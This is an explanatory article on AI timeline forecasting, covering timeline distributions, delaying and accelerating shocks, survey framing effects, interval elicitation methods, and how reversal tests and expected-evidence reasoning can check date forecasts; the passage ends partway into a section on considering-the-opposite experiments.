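# Reversal tests and structured scenario exercises in AI timeline forecasting

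## What AI timeline forecasts are and why accelerating surprises may be left out

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or impact. Researchers, AI company staff and policy analysts use these forecasts to decide what to work on, what to fund and how soon a law or a safety method has to be ready. Two forecasts may give different dates only because they define the level differently. Some people forecast AI that could do any job now done remotely. Others forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, or transformative AI, which could change the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

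Forecasters also have to allow for events that nobody can foresee. Wars, regulation and technical obstacles, which would all delay the date, come readily to mind. Events that would bring it forward may get less thought. A set of exercises, some borrowed from psychology, is meant to correct that imbalance where it exists.

### Reading a timeline distribution

A careful forecaster spreads probability over possible arrival dates instead of naming a single year. Forecasters usually summarise this timeline distribution with three dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have arrived. The forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI arrives before the 10th percentile, and a 10% chance that it arrives after the 90th percentile or never. The span between these two percentiles is the 80% interval.

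*Broad Timelines* (March 2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The early end of the interval is about 9 years before the median, while the late end is almost 90 years after it. The thin stretch of probability far into the future is called the long tail. It exists partly because transformative AI cannot arrive before today, which limits the early side, while a missing idea could delay it for decades. The early side still matters, since Ord gives roughly a one in five chance of arrival within five years and, in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, would not rule out arrival within nine months.

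A single date doesn't show how widely a forecast's probability is spread. Ord illustrates this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In early 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord points out that if the median is reported as "4 years", almost anyone who hears it will picture something between three and five.

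Forecasters can be close together at the early end of their forecasts and far apart at the late end. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published their August forecasts for a narrower milestone, the "automated coder". An AI meets their definition if the leading AI company, forced to give up either its human software engineers or the use of AI for coding, would let the engineers go.

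| Forecaster and milestone | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, transformative AI | about 2029 | 2038 | about 2126 |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead, automated coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland, automated coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for when the automated coder would arrive were five months apart at the 10th percentile and forty years apart at the 90th. They disagreed mostly about how long it might take if it did not come soon.

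### Shocks in both directions

Most distributions have a main story behind them, often a trend carried forward. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, includes a simple extrapolation from revenue. Frontier AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and if that revenue kept growing about 4.1-fold annually, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. A shock is an event outside the main story that would change the arrival date. A delaying shock would make AI arrive later than in the main story, and an accelerating shock would make it arrive earlier.

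A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would be a delaying shock because it would deprive the West of its biggest source of chips. Ord mentions such an invasion as something that may have happened by 2035. Another delaying shock would be a government order to stop or slow the training of large models.

Accelerating shocks have occurred recently. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, were a decade from working properly. Two months later he had reversed that view after trying new ones. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says very useful agents arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed, with no progress he could see on supposed obstacles such as continual learning, the ability of a model to keep learning on the job.

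A bigger surprise followed in the autumn. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was making research progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Their model, less than three months old, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the METR report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration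 set in its own safety policy.

Both delaying examples, wars and laws, are familiar kinds of events that people can name before they happen. The accelerating examples were technical developments that many forecasters recognised as shocks only after they had occurred, which may be one reason they are harder to list. But an event is a shock only if it departs from a forecaster's main scenario, and a forecaster who already expected AI to double the speed of AI research by late 2026 had nothing to revise.

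Since August, Lifland and colleagues have forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so their forecasts exclude slowdowns from laws and deliberate pauses. Their earlier documentation implied that they allowed for such slowdowns, although some of the group assumed none. Someone who adds three years for regulation to a forecast of this kind is therefore answering a different question.

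### Unknown blockers and unknown accelerants

People may allow for surprises that delay AI but not for those that speed it up. This concern came up in the comments on *AI Timelines* (2023), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong in which Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for the automation of nearly all remote work. One reader had noticed people adding fudge factors to their timelines for "unknown unknowns", the things nobody has thought of yet. Another commenter replied that unknown unknowns should widen a distribution in both directions, since there are unknown accelerants as well as unknown blockers, and that many people make "a huge mistake" by widening it only towards later dates.

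The first reader answered that, in their experience of civil engineering and of bringing consumer products to market, the unknowns had been mostly blockers. The reader granted that surprises seemed to have been split about evenly, or even to have leaned towards accelerants, for Moore's law (the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip) and the efficiency of solar panels. They asked why some fields have more blockers and others more accelerants. The reply addressed only the engineering cases, arguing that people who plan projects are too optimistic about time, so the delays reflect how they forecast and are little evidence about the world.

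Whether surprises delay or speed up progress may depend partly on how the work is structured. A bridge can't open until every necessary step is complete, so the slowest step determines the date. With solar panels, many firms try different methods, and the best one determines the pace of progress. AI development has some of both. New data centres need chips, power and buildings together, while rival companies try different training methods and copy whichever works.

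Suppose a forecaster has a 10th percentile of 2030, a median of 2036 and a 90th percentile of 2055. Allowing for unknowns that could speed up or slow down progress might change these dates to 2029, 2036 and 2065. Allowing only for unknown blockers might change them to 2031, 2039 and 2065. The 90th percentile is the same either way, but allowing only for blockers also moves the median later and makes early dates less likely.

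Current forecasters do move their dates later to allow for unknown unknowns. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead lists "other unknown unknowns, which should shift the median later" and cuts the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The same list includes higher expected spending on AI infrastructure and signs that models were already good at choosing research directions, both of which point to earlier dates. Only the unnamed factors are all assumed to cause delay. One argument for this, which Halstead makes about the period after the automated coder arrives, is that real AI research has many more interacting steps than an idealised model contains, and an omitted step can turn out to be a bottleneck. But a model can also omit accelerating factors, and three months later this one turned out to have badly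 underestimated how fast AI was speeding up research.

The main general reason to expect delays is the planning fallacy, the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but the actual average was 55.5 days, excluding four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. In another study, students who thought aloud while predicting talked mainly about how the work ahead would unfold and neglected how long earlier work had taken. Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described the fallacy in 1979, had attributed it to this neglect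 of past cases. Flyvbjerg's *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) gives the same explanation for large projects, whose planners assume something close to the best case and end up "over budget, over time".

How far the planning fallacy applies to AI forecasts depends on who is forecasting. A company that announces a date for its own next system is planning a project, so the thesis students are a fair comparison. An outsider estimating when some company will build transformative AI is predicting other people's work. In the last of their five studies, Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when somebody else would finish a task, and the observers overestimated how long it would take. The planning fallacy is therefore a good reason to add time to a developer's schedule, but a weaker reason to add time to an outsider's estimate, which may already include extra time.

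### Moving a forecast and improving it

Four kinds of exercise are meant to help forecasters consider accelerating events as carefully as delaying ones. In a reversal test, the forecaster asks the same question with the direction of change flipped and must explain any mismatch between the answers. For example, someone who would add two years to a forecast if chip supply halved must also say how much they would subtract if it doubled. A pre-mortem, in which people assume that a plan or forecast has failed and write down why, can be paired with an early-arrival exercise, in which they assume that AI came much sooner than forecast and write down how. Forecasters can also list equal numbers of delaying and accelerating events before revising any estimate. Finally, some critics can argue that the forecast's dates are too early while others argue that they are too late.

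Any of these may move a forecast, and a fair one may move it later as well as earlier. Someone who relies mainly on an AI company's own schedule could well find that the events they neglected are delays. The new forecast may not be more accurate than the old one, as the thesis study shows. Buehler and colleagues also asked their students when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The average prediction rose from 33.9 days to 48.6, which cut the average underestimate from 21.6 days to 6.9. But the average error, ignoring direction, went from 22.6 days to 23.2. Later dates improved the predictions of students who were going to run over and worsened those of students whose first guess had been about right, and these effects roughly cancelled out across the group. Moving every AI timeline earlier to make up for neglected accelerants could fail in the same way.

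Buehler and colleagues could check the students' predictions because the students handed in their theses. AI forecasters often have to judge an adjustment before the milestone they are forecasting has arrived. An earlier model gave a median of December 2028 for a "superhuman coder" (a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder), and Lifland pushed the date back to 2030 to allow for unknown unknowns. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland was glad of the adjustment because 2030 now looked closer to the truth. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, an AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. If that is right, both coder dates were too late and the adjustment made the forecast worse.

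## Recording a forecast before any exercise begins

Readers can judge Lifland's allowance for unknown unknowns because the dates with and without it are both on record. A forecaster who starts listing wars or breakthroughs without first writing down a date has only a memory of the old forecast to compare with the new one, and the exercise may have changed that memory. So the first step is to write down the forecast, the exact question it answers, the day of writing and any assumptions about wars, laws or deliberate pauses. After the exercise, the forecaster answers the same question again, with its wording unchanged.

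The words matter a great deal. Surveys of AI researchers have produced dates decades apart for what looks like a single event.

### Which event, and who decides that it has happened

The best-known example is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), for which the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The average forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The two earlier surveys in the series had similar gaps.

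| Survey | 10% date, all tasks | 10% date, all occupations | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

These forecasts are out of date. Even the newest are more than three years old, and the 50% date for tasks had just moved 13 years earlier between one survey and the next. The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is still instructive, because a job is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job.

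Grace and colleagues do not know how much of the gap is due to wording alone. Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who expected a major war could therefore ignore it when estimating the date for tasks, but not when estimating the date for occupations. The instruction also excludes the worst shocks that would delay AI, but none that would speed it up.

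Before giving a date for full automation, the occupations group also gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Grace and colleagues think working through these examples could conceivably have shifted the final answer. If so, the questions acted as an unintended scenario exercise, and no one recorded the respondents' forecasts for full automation beforehand.

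In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander gives a simpler explanation for the gap in the 2016 survey. Many respondents may never have thought about human-level AI in these terms and may have made up an answer on the spot, so small changes in wording had large effects. On this account, forecasters who have already built a model or defended their dates in public should be harder to sway.

Some definitions require machines to outperform people at most tasks rather than all of them. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), human-level machine intelligence meant that machines could collectively outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. A single task that is hard to automate can delay the forecast date by decades if the definition requires every task, but not if the threshold is 90%. The baseline should include such thresholds in full.

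Someone also has to judge when a milestone has been reached, and experts can be slow to notice. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading human players at poker, and Alexander reports that three judges all counted this as meeting the survey's poker milestone. Grace kept the milestone in the 2022 survey so that the questions would match those of 2016, and the experts' median forecast for it was 2027. Forecasters this out of date would change their forecasts on hearing the news. If they heard it during an exercise, the change would look like an effect of the exercise. It is better to bring everyone up to date before recording the baseline.

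### A year for each probability, or a probability for each year

In the fixed-probability format, forecasters name the years by which they think the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. In the fixed-year format, they give the chance that it will happen within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. A perfectly consistent forecaster would describe the same distribution either way.

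Grace and colleagues gave each format to a random half of their respondents. The fixed-probability group's forecast reached a 50% chance of machines that can do every task after 17 years, and the fixed-year group's after 34. The fixed-year format had produced later dates in the earlier surveys too. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight in the combined date of 2047.

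They also deliberately kept a mistake from an earlier survey. Most of the fixed-year questions had 50 years as the longest horizon, but the one about all tasks had 40. Correcting it would have made the answers harder to compare with the old ones. For the same reason, a forecaster who spots a flaw in the baseline question halfway through an exercise should keep that question for the second forecast and can add an improved version alongside it.

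The effect of an exercise can be compared with these gaps. Changing the format doubled the time to the 50% date, and changing tasks to occupations nearly quadrupled it, from 24 years to 93. Proportions are more useful here than years, since a 17-year shift would make no sense for someone who expects AI within five. If a forecaster's median moves from six years away to seven after an exercise, and the wording stayed the same, the exercise may well have caused the change. But the change is proportionally far smaller than the survey's format effect, so it would be rash to treat it as a discovery about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still lists framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

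The comparison is rough because the survey compared different people, while an exercise compares the same people before and after. A forecaster can also reduce the problem by answering in both formats and settling any contradiction before the exercise starts. Someone who names 2034 as the 50% date but gives only a 35% chance by 2034 doesn't yet have a baseline. Checking for plain errors is also useful. In the 2023 survey, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible because anything that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043.

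### Leaving room for "never"

Some people think a milestone may never arrive, but a question that asks only for a year has no option for that answer. Several of the 2023 respondents typed "never" or "infinity" when asked for the year of a given probability. Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100 million years and found that the exact figure made no difference to their results. Other researchers have treated very late dates as errors. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about when AI might have experiences of its own, excludes every year from 9999 onwards from its analysis of the fixed-probability answers. This would have removed anyone who typed a huge number to mean "never", making the remaining dates earlier on average.

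The fixed-year format avoids this difficulty because a person who doubts that AI will ever arrive can give low probabilities for every year. A forecaster who prefers to name years can first give the probability that the event happens by some distant date, and then say when it would happen, assuming it does.

Even with the answers fixed, the analyst must use judgement in two steps, which Adamczewski (2024) separates in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*: fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers, and combining the curves. Adamczewski's preferred analysis of the AI Impacts surveys pools tasks with occupations, and in a chart reproduced in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, the median expert gives 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The headline from the 2023 survey was 50% by 2047. The organiser of a group exercise should choose the calculation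 before seeing the second set of forecasts, because the choice of method could otherwise create a shift on its own.

### Asking for the tails

The early and late ends of a forecast need the most care, because people usually set them too close together. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that ranges people are 90% sure of typically contain the true value about half the time. They compared information technology professionals with students on questions about the IT industry and about the students' university, and found the experts about as overconfident as the novices.

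Overconfidence depends partly on how people are asked for an interval. Soll and Klayman (2004) compared two ways of getting an 80% interval. They asked some people for a single range that they were 80% sure of, and others for two numbers, one with a 90% chance of being below the truth and one with a 90% chance of being above it. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), the single range made people more overconfident. One possible reason is that thinking about each end separately brings more evidence to mind. But asking for two numbers only partly solved the problem. Soll and Klayman found that people's intervals were systematically too narrow, in some cases only 40% as wide as their knowledge justified.

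Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, went further by making people consider every possible answer. They divided the full range into bins and asked people to give each bin a probability, so that the total was 100%. To get a 90% interval, they started from the most probable bin and added its neighbours until the total reached 90%. They compared the results with 90% ranges that people had stated directly.

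| Experiment | Participants | Quantity to estimate | Stated 90% ranges containing the truth | 90% intervals from bins containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | Pittsburgh's high temperature a month ahead | 74% | 88% |
| 2 | 116 | Washington's high temperature a month ahead | 29% | 74% |
| 3 | 334 | Years when 20th-century US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

The intervals from bins did better in every experiment, although in the last two they still contained the truth well under 90% of the time. Their midpoints were no closer to the truth, so the improvement came from intervals that were wider or better placed at the edges. In the third experiment, the intervals from bins averaged 36 years wide, against 18 for the stated ranges. The first experiment also asked for lower and upper limits separately, as Soll and Klayman did, and these intervals contained the truth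 74% of the time, no better than a single range. However, every participant in that experiment used all three methods in random order, so one answer could have influenced the next.

In the third experiment, people who began with stated ranges made them 15.6 years wide on average, while people who had already answered eight questions with bins gave ranges averaging 20.8 years. A baseline taken with bins can therefore change how someone thinks before the exercise begins. If the first forecast is a plain range and the second uses bins, the forecast may widen even if the exercise did nothing.

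For an AI timeline, the bins might be before 2028, 2028 to 2029, 2030 to 2034, 2035 to 2049, 2050 to 2100, and after 2100 or never. The number and placement of bins can affect the forecast. In the second experiment, people given twenty bins assigned some probability to 6.4 of them on average, compared with 4.2 for people given ten. But the twenty bins were smaller, so the people who used them still gave narrower intervals. Haran and colleagues also suspected that people took the outermost bins as a hint about where the answer could reasonably lie. Someone who sees one bin before 2030 and six after it may similarly take the layout as a hint about the date. The gains may not fully carry over to AI timelines, because temperatures and election dates are easier to estimate than the arrival of a technology that nobody has built.

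A forecaster who finds bins too laborious could use a four-step method from an abstract quoted in *How To Survey Confidence*. Experts gave a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then rated their confidence that the truth lay between the limits. Intervals adjusted to 80% confidence contained the truth 68% of the time, a substantial improvement on earlier studies.

### An example from an expert panel

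The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). Its eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

One question was about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same announcement gives a different test, outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so anyone reusing the question should copy it from the survey itself.

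Panelists gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year when this would happen if it did. They were predicting a vote, which could come well after the technology, as the poker milestone suggests. An AI that a company kept to itself would not count.

The median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it happens by then, the median expert saw a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these three figures by 0.8 accounts for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, and gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two puts the 50% date at about 2057. The announcement's headline gives a median of 2050, which a reader could easily mistake for the even-odds date and be seven years out. The forecast has no 90% date because it reaches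 only 80% by 2100.

Both parts belong in a baseline because an exercise can change either one. If a forecaster with these numbers raised the 80% to 90% and kept the conditional years the same, the even-odds date would move about four years earlier, to 2053. A baseline containing only the conditional years would not show this change.

The median 80% and the median 2050 may come from different panelists, so combining them can produce a forecast that no panelist holds. For example, three panelists might put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, at 50%, 20% and 90% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' own chances of agreement by 2050 are 30%, 16% and about 86%, with a median of 30%.

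Group averages can also hide changes in individual forecasts. LEAP asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale with a top level of 10. Participants saw nine months of news between the two ratings but did no exercise. The experts' average rose by only 0.2, but 15% of participants raised their ratings by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

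## Reversal tests and how to apply them to a date forecast

After recording a baseline, a forecaster can try the reversal test, the simplest of the exercises. Two philosophers devised it to check opinions about what would be good or bad, so it needs some adapting for date forecasts.

### The original test and its critics

Bostrom and Ord (2006) wrote *The Reversal Test* to help detect status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. (Ord later wrote *Broad Timelines*.) As evidence of this bias, they describe a survey in which California electricity customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% preferred their own service, and only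 5.8% chose the first group's.

Their main example is a medically safe way to raise human intelligence. Some people think this would do more harm than good, for instance because smarter people would invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord would ask them whether it would be good to lower intelligence safely instead. Almost everyone would say no. But anyone who rejects both changes must believe that human intelligence is now at a local optimum, a level from which a small step in either direction makes things worse. If they can't give a reason to believe that, Bostrom and Ord suspect that status quo bias was behind the original objection.

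They are suspicious because local optima are rare. Of the many levels intelligence could have, only a few can be local optima, so from almost any level a small change in one direction would be an improvement. It would be quite a coincidence if human intelligence happened to be at a local optimum today, so the burden of proof is on whoever thinks it is.

Defenders of the status quo can sometimes meet this burden. Evolution may already have produced the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. Making a change may be more trouble than it is worth, which could justify the United States in not going metric. The possible losses may be much larger than the possible gains. Or a defender may hold that morality concerns only people who will exist anyway, so nobody has a duty to create cleverer ones.

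Bostrom and Ord think none of these arguments works for intelligence. Evolution adapted people to a life without reading or arithmetic, for example, and the difficulties of adjusting to cleverer people would be temporary while the benefits would be permanent. But they accept that the status quo is sometimes best. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and leave people with clothes, buildings and vehicles of the wrong size. They also find the test less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum.

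Bostrom and Ord designed a stronger version, the double reversal test, to deal with objections about risk and the cost of change. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. People use a new gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone cleverer than people were before the poisoning. If people decide they shouldn't add more poison to prevent this, they are accepting the same result as if they had used the therapy with no poison at all. Their decision already allows for the risks and costs of having a cleverer population. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for the therapy even if the water is never poisoned.

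In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that the burden of proof in Bostrom and Ord's reversal test needs to be stated more clearly, that defenders of the status quo can meet it in a way the two missed, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose.

Clarke also disputes Bostrom and Ord's example of a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe has no way of foreseeing literature or music. Clarke replies that the more intelligent tribe would probably live longer, but that there is no good reason to think it would be happier. Bostrom and Ord might answer that biases would stop the tribe from weighing the benefits fairly. Clarke finds such arguments speculative because people's many biases conflict and combine in unexpected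 ways.

The same difficulty arises with AI timelines. A forecaster may be prone to the planning fallacy, which makes dates too early, and may also neglect accelerating shocks, which makes them too late. Failing a reversal test suggests that the forecaster is inconsistent, but it doesn't show which bias is stronger.

The original test concerns values, so using it on forecasts is an adaptation. The LessWrong entry likewise presents it as a check on judgements about the preferred value of a quantity. Someone who forecasts transformative AI in 2036 isn't claiming that 2036 would be the best year for it, so the argument about local optima gives no reason to distrust the forecast. Forecasters can still flip the direction of a question and demand a reason if the answers don't match, but each adapted version of the test needs its own account of which answers ought to match.

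### Flipping the shock

The first version tests the size of an effect. The forecaster asks how many years a slowdown in chip supply would add to the forecast, and how many years an equal speedup would remove. A forecaster who would add three years for the slowdown but remove none for the speedup has to explain the difference.

A forecaster's two answers can differ in size and still be consistent. Suppose ten years of work remain at today's pace. If the pace doubles permanently, the work takes five years, so AI arrives five years earlier. If the pace halves permanently, the work takes twenty years, so AI arrives ten years later. In general, if W years of work remain at today's pace and the pace changes permanently to s times today's, AI arrives in W ÷ s years.

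A temporary change has the opposite asymmetry. If the pace halves for two years and then recovers, only one year's work gets done in that time, so AI arrives one year late. If the pace doubles for two years, four years' work gets done, and AI arrives two years early. Running at s times the original pace for D years delays AI by (1 − s) × D years, where a negative delay means it arrives early, provided the work doesn't finish before the change ends.

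| Pace compared with today | Change in the date if permanent | Change in the date if it lasts two years |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 10 years later | 1 year later |
| Two-thirds | 5 years later | 8 months later |
| One and a half times | 3 years 4 months earlier | 1 year earlier |
| Double | 5 years earlier | 2 years earlier |

So before answering, the forecaster should decide how long the shock would last and what "equally" means. Doubling cancels halving, and multiplying by one and a half cancels a cut to two-thirds. But a 50% cut and a 50% rise do not cancel, although they sound equal. On a ten-year forecast, a permanent 50% cut adds ten years, while a permanent 50% rise saves only three years and four months.

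A reversal test that treats faster and slower progress evenly can still move a forecaster's average date later. Suppose the forecast date is ten years away at the current pace, and the pace is equally likely to double or halve permanently, but may also stay the same. The median remains ten years away. But the average of five and twenty years is twelve and a half, so the average date moves later by up to two and a half years, depending on how likely a change in pace is.

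Bostrom and Ord's double test suggests a follow-up question: "When the shock ends, would I remove the added years?" Suppose a chip shortage halves the pace of progress, and the forecaster, believing it permanent, moves the forecast from ten years away to twenty. The shortage then ends after two years, having delayed progress by one. Arrival should now be eleven years from the original starting point, so the forecaster should remove nine of the ten added years. A forecaster who removes only four or five is still counting delay from a shortage that has ended.

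A mismatch can have good reasons unrelated to this arithmetic. Extra chips are no use to a company that can't get enough electricity to run them, but losing chips it already uses would slow it down at once. Faster supply might then save almost no time, and a forecaster who explains this has passed the test. The explanation should be specific enough to check. In this case, the forecaster should expect extra chips to matter more if the company later secures the electricity.

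The question also leaves out how likely each shock is. Someone may think that a halving and a doubling would have the effects in the table and still believe that a halving is three times as likely as a doubling, but they would need to defend that belief separately.

Some shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan, have no opposite. Bostrom and Ord restrict their test to quantities that can vary continuously, and a forecaster can stay within that limit by reversing the invasion's effect on such a quantity, for example the number of advanced chips reaching AI companies each year. If a shock changes no such quantity, skipping the test is better than inventing an opposite.

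### Flipping the evidence

When a new model or test result comes out, forecasters revising their dates can also ask, "Had this result come out the other way, would I have moved as far?" Someone who brings the date forward after every success and explains away every failure will end up with a short timeline whatever happens, and the opposite habit will produce a long one.

Probability theory gives an exact standard for this version. Let H be the arrival of AI by some fixed year and E a good result. P(H | E) is the probability of H once E has happened. Then

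P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

A forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. This rule, called conservation of expected evidence, means that a forecaster who expects a coming result to raise their probability on average should raise it now.

Say a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and is waiting to hear whether a new model can complete a long research project alone. They think success has a 40% chance and would raise their forecast to 39%. The rule then fixes what they must do if the model fails:

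P(H | not E) = (0.30 − 0.40 × 0.39) ÷ 0.60 = 0.24

So a failure must lower the forecast to 24%. That is a fall of six points, whereas a success would have raised it by nine, so the answer to "would I have moved as far?" is no. The less likely result should move the forecast further. The probability times the size of the shift must be the same for both results, and here 0.40 × 9 and 0.60 × 6 are both 3.6.

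If the same forecaster would stay at 30% after a failure, the average of their future forecasts is 0.40 × 39% + 0.60 × 30%, or 33.6%. They should either adopt 33.6% today or lower their forecast after a failure. Conversely, a forecaster who would drop to 24% after a failure but stay at 30% after a success has an average of 26.4%, and should either lower today's forecast or raise the one they would make after a success. In both cases the rule shows that the forecasts are inconsistent, but not which number is wrong.

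A rare surprise can justify a much larger change in a forecast than its absence does. The recent speed-up at Anthropic, which had a probability below 4% in Lifland and colleagues' model, is an example of such a surprise. Suppose a forecaster gives a result like this a 4% chance, puts AGI by 2030 at 30%, and would move to 60% if the result occurred. If it doesn't occur, the forecast should fall only to 28.75%. Forecasters who react strongly to startling news and hardly at all to a quiet month may therefore be consistent. But they should still lower their forecasts slightly after each quiet month, and these small cuts should add up if the surprise keeps not happening.

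This check is easy to cheat, even unintentionally, once the result is known, because a forecaster can then choose a chance of good news that makes almost any pair of reactions look consistent. A rise of nine points after good news and a fall of six after bad news are consistent if good news had a 40% chance, and a rise of nine and a fall of one are consistent if it had a 10% chance. It is therefore best to write down beforehand the chance of good news and the forecast after each outcome. The forecasts should be probabilities of arrival by a fixed year, because median dates don't average the way the rule requires.

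### Flipping the adjustment

The last version of the test is for changes that no particular event or result prompted. A forecaster who has moved a date later asks whether they would have accepted an equally vague reason to move it earlier. The test could be applied to Halstead's allowance for unknown unknowns, which moves the median later. The opposite allowance would move it earlier for equally unnamed reasons, and anyone who would reject that as too vague has to explain why the later shift is acceptable.

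Under the reversal test, a forecaster must apply the same standard of evidence to adding time as to subtracting it. The test doesn't settle what counts as a good reason for either change, and neither does arithmetic or probability theory. A forecaster's past record would be a respectable reason. If 14 of their last 20 predicted milestones arrived later than their median dates, that is some reason to add time, and if 14 arrived earlier, it is some reason to subtract it. This is still fairly weak evidence, since 20 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

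The question works equally well for forecasters with short timelines. Someone who cut two years from their forecast after an impressive demonstration, because progress "felt faster", should ask whether they would have added two years after a month in which progress felt slower. If not, it may be fair to put the two years back.

A forecaster who fails the test can drop the adjustment or replace it with a specific reason that could turn out to be false. Adding a vague accelerating adjustment to cancel the vague delaying one also passes the test, but it leaves the forecast with two bad reasons instead of one. It helps if a colleague writes the flipped reason, because the person who made the adjustment is a poor judge of whether the two are equally vague.

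### Experiments on considering the opposite

Nobody appears to have published a trial of a reversal test on AI timelines. The nearest evidence comes from psychology experiments in which people had to consider that the opposite of their beliefs might be true.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) come closest to reversing the evidence in *Considering the opposite*. They told people evaluating research to imagine that the same study had produced the opposite result, and to ask whether they would have judged it the same way. They reasoned that people go wrong by failing to consider possibilities that conflict with their beliefs, a failure Francis Bacon had noted centuries before.

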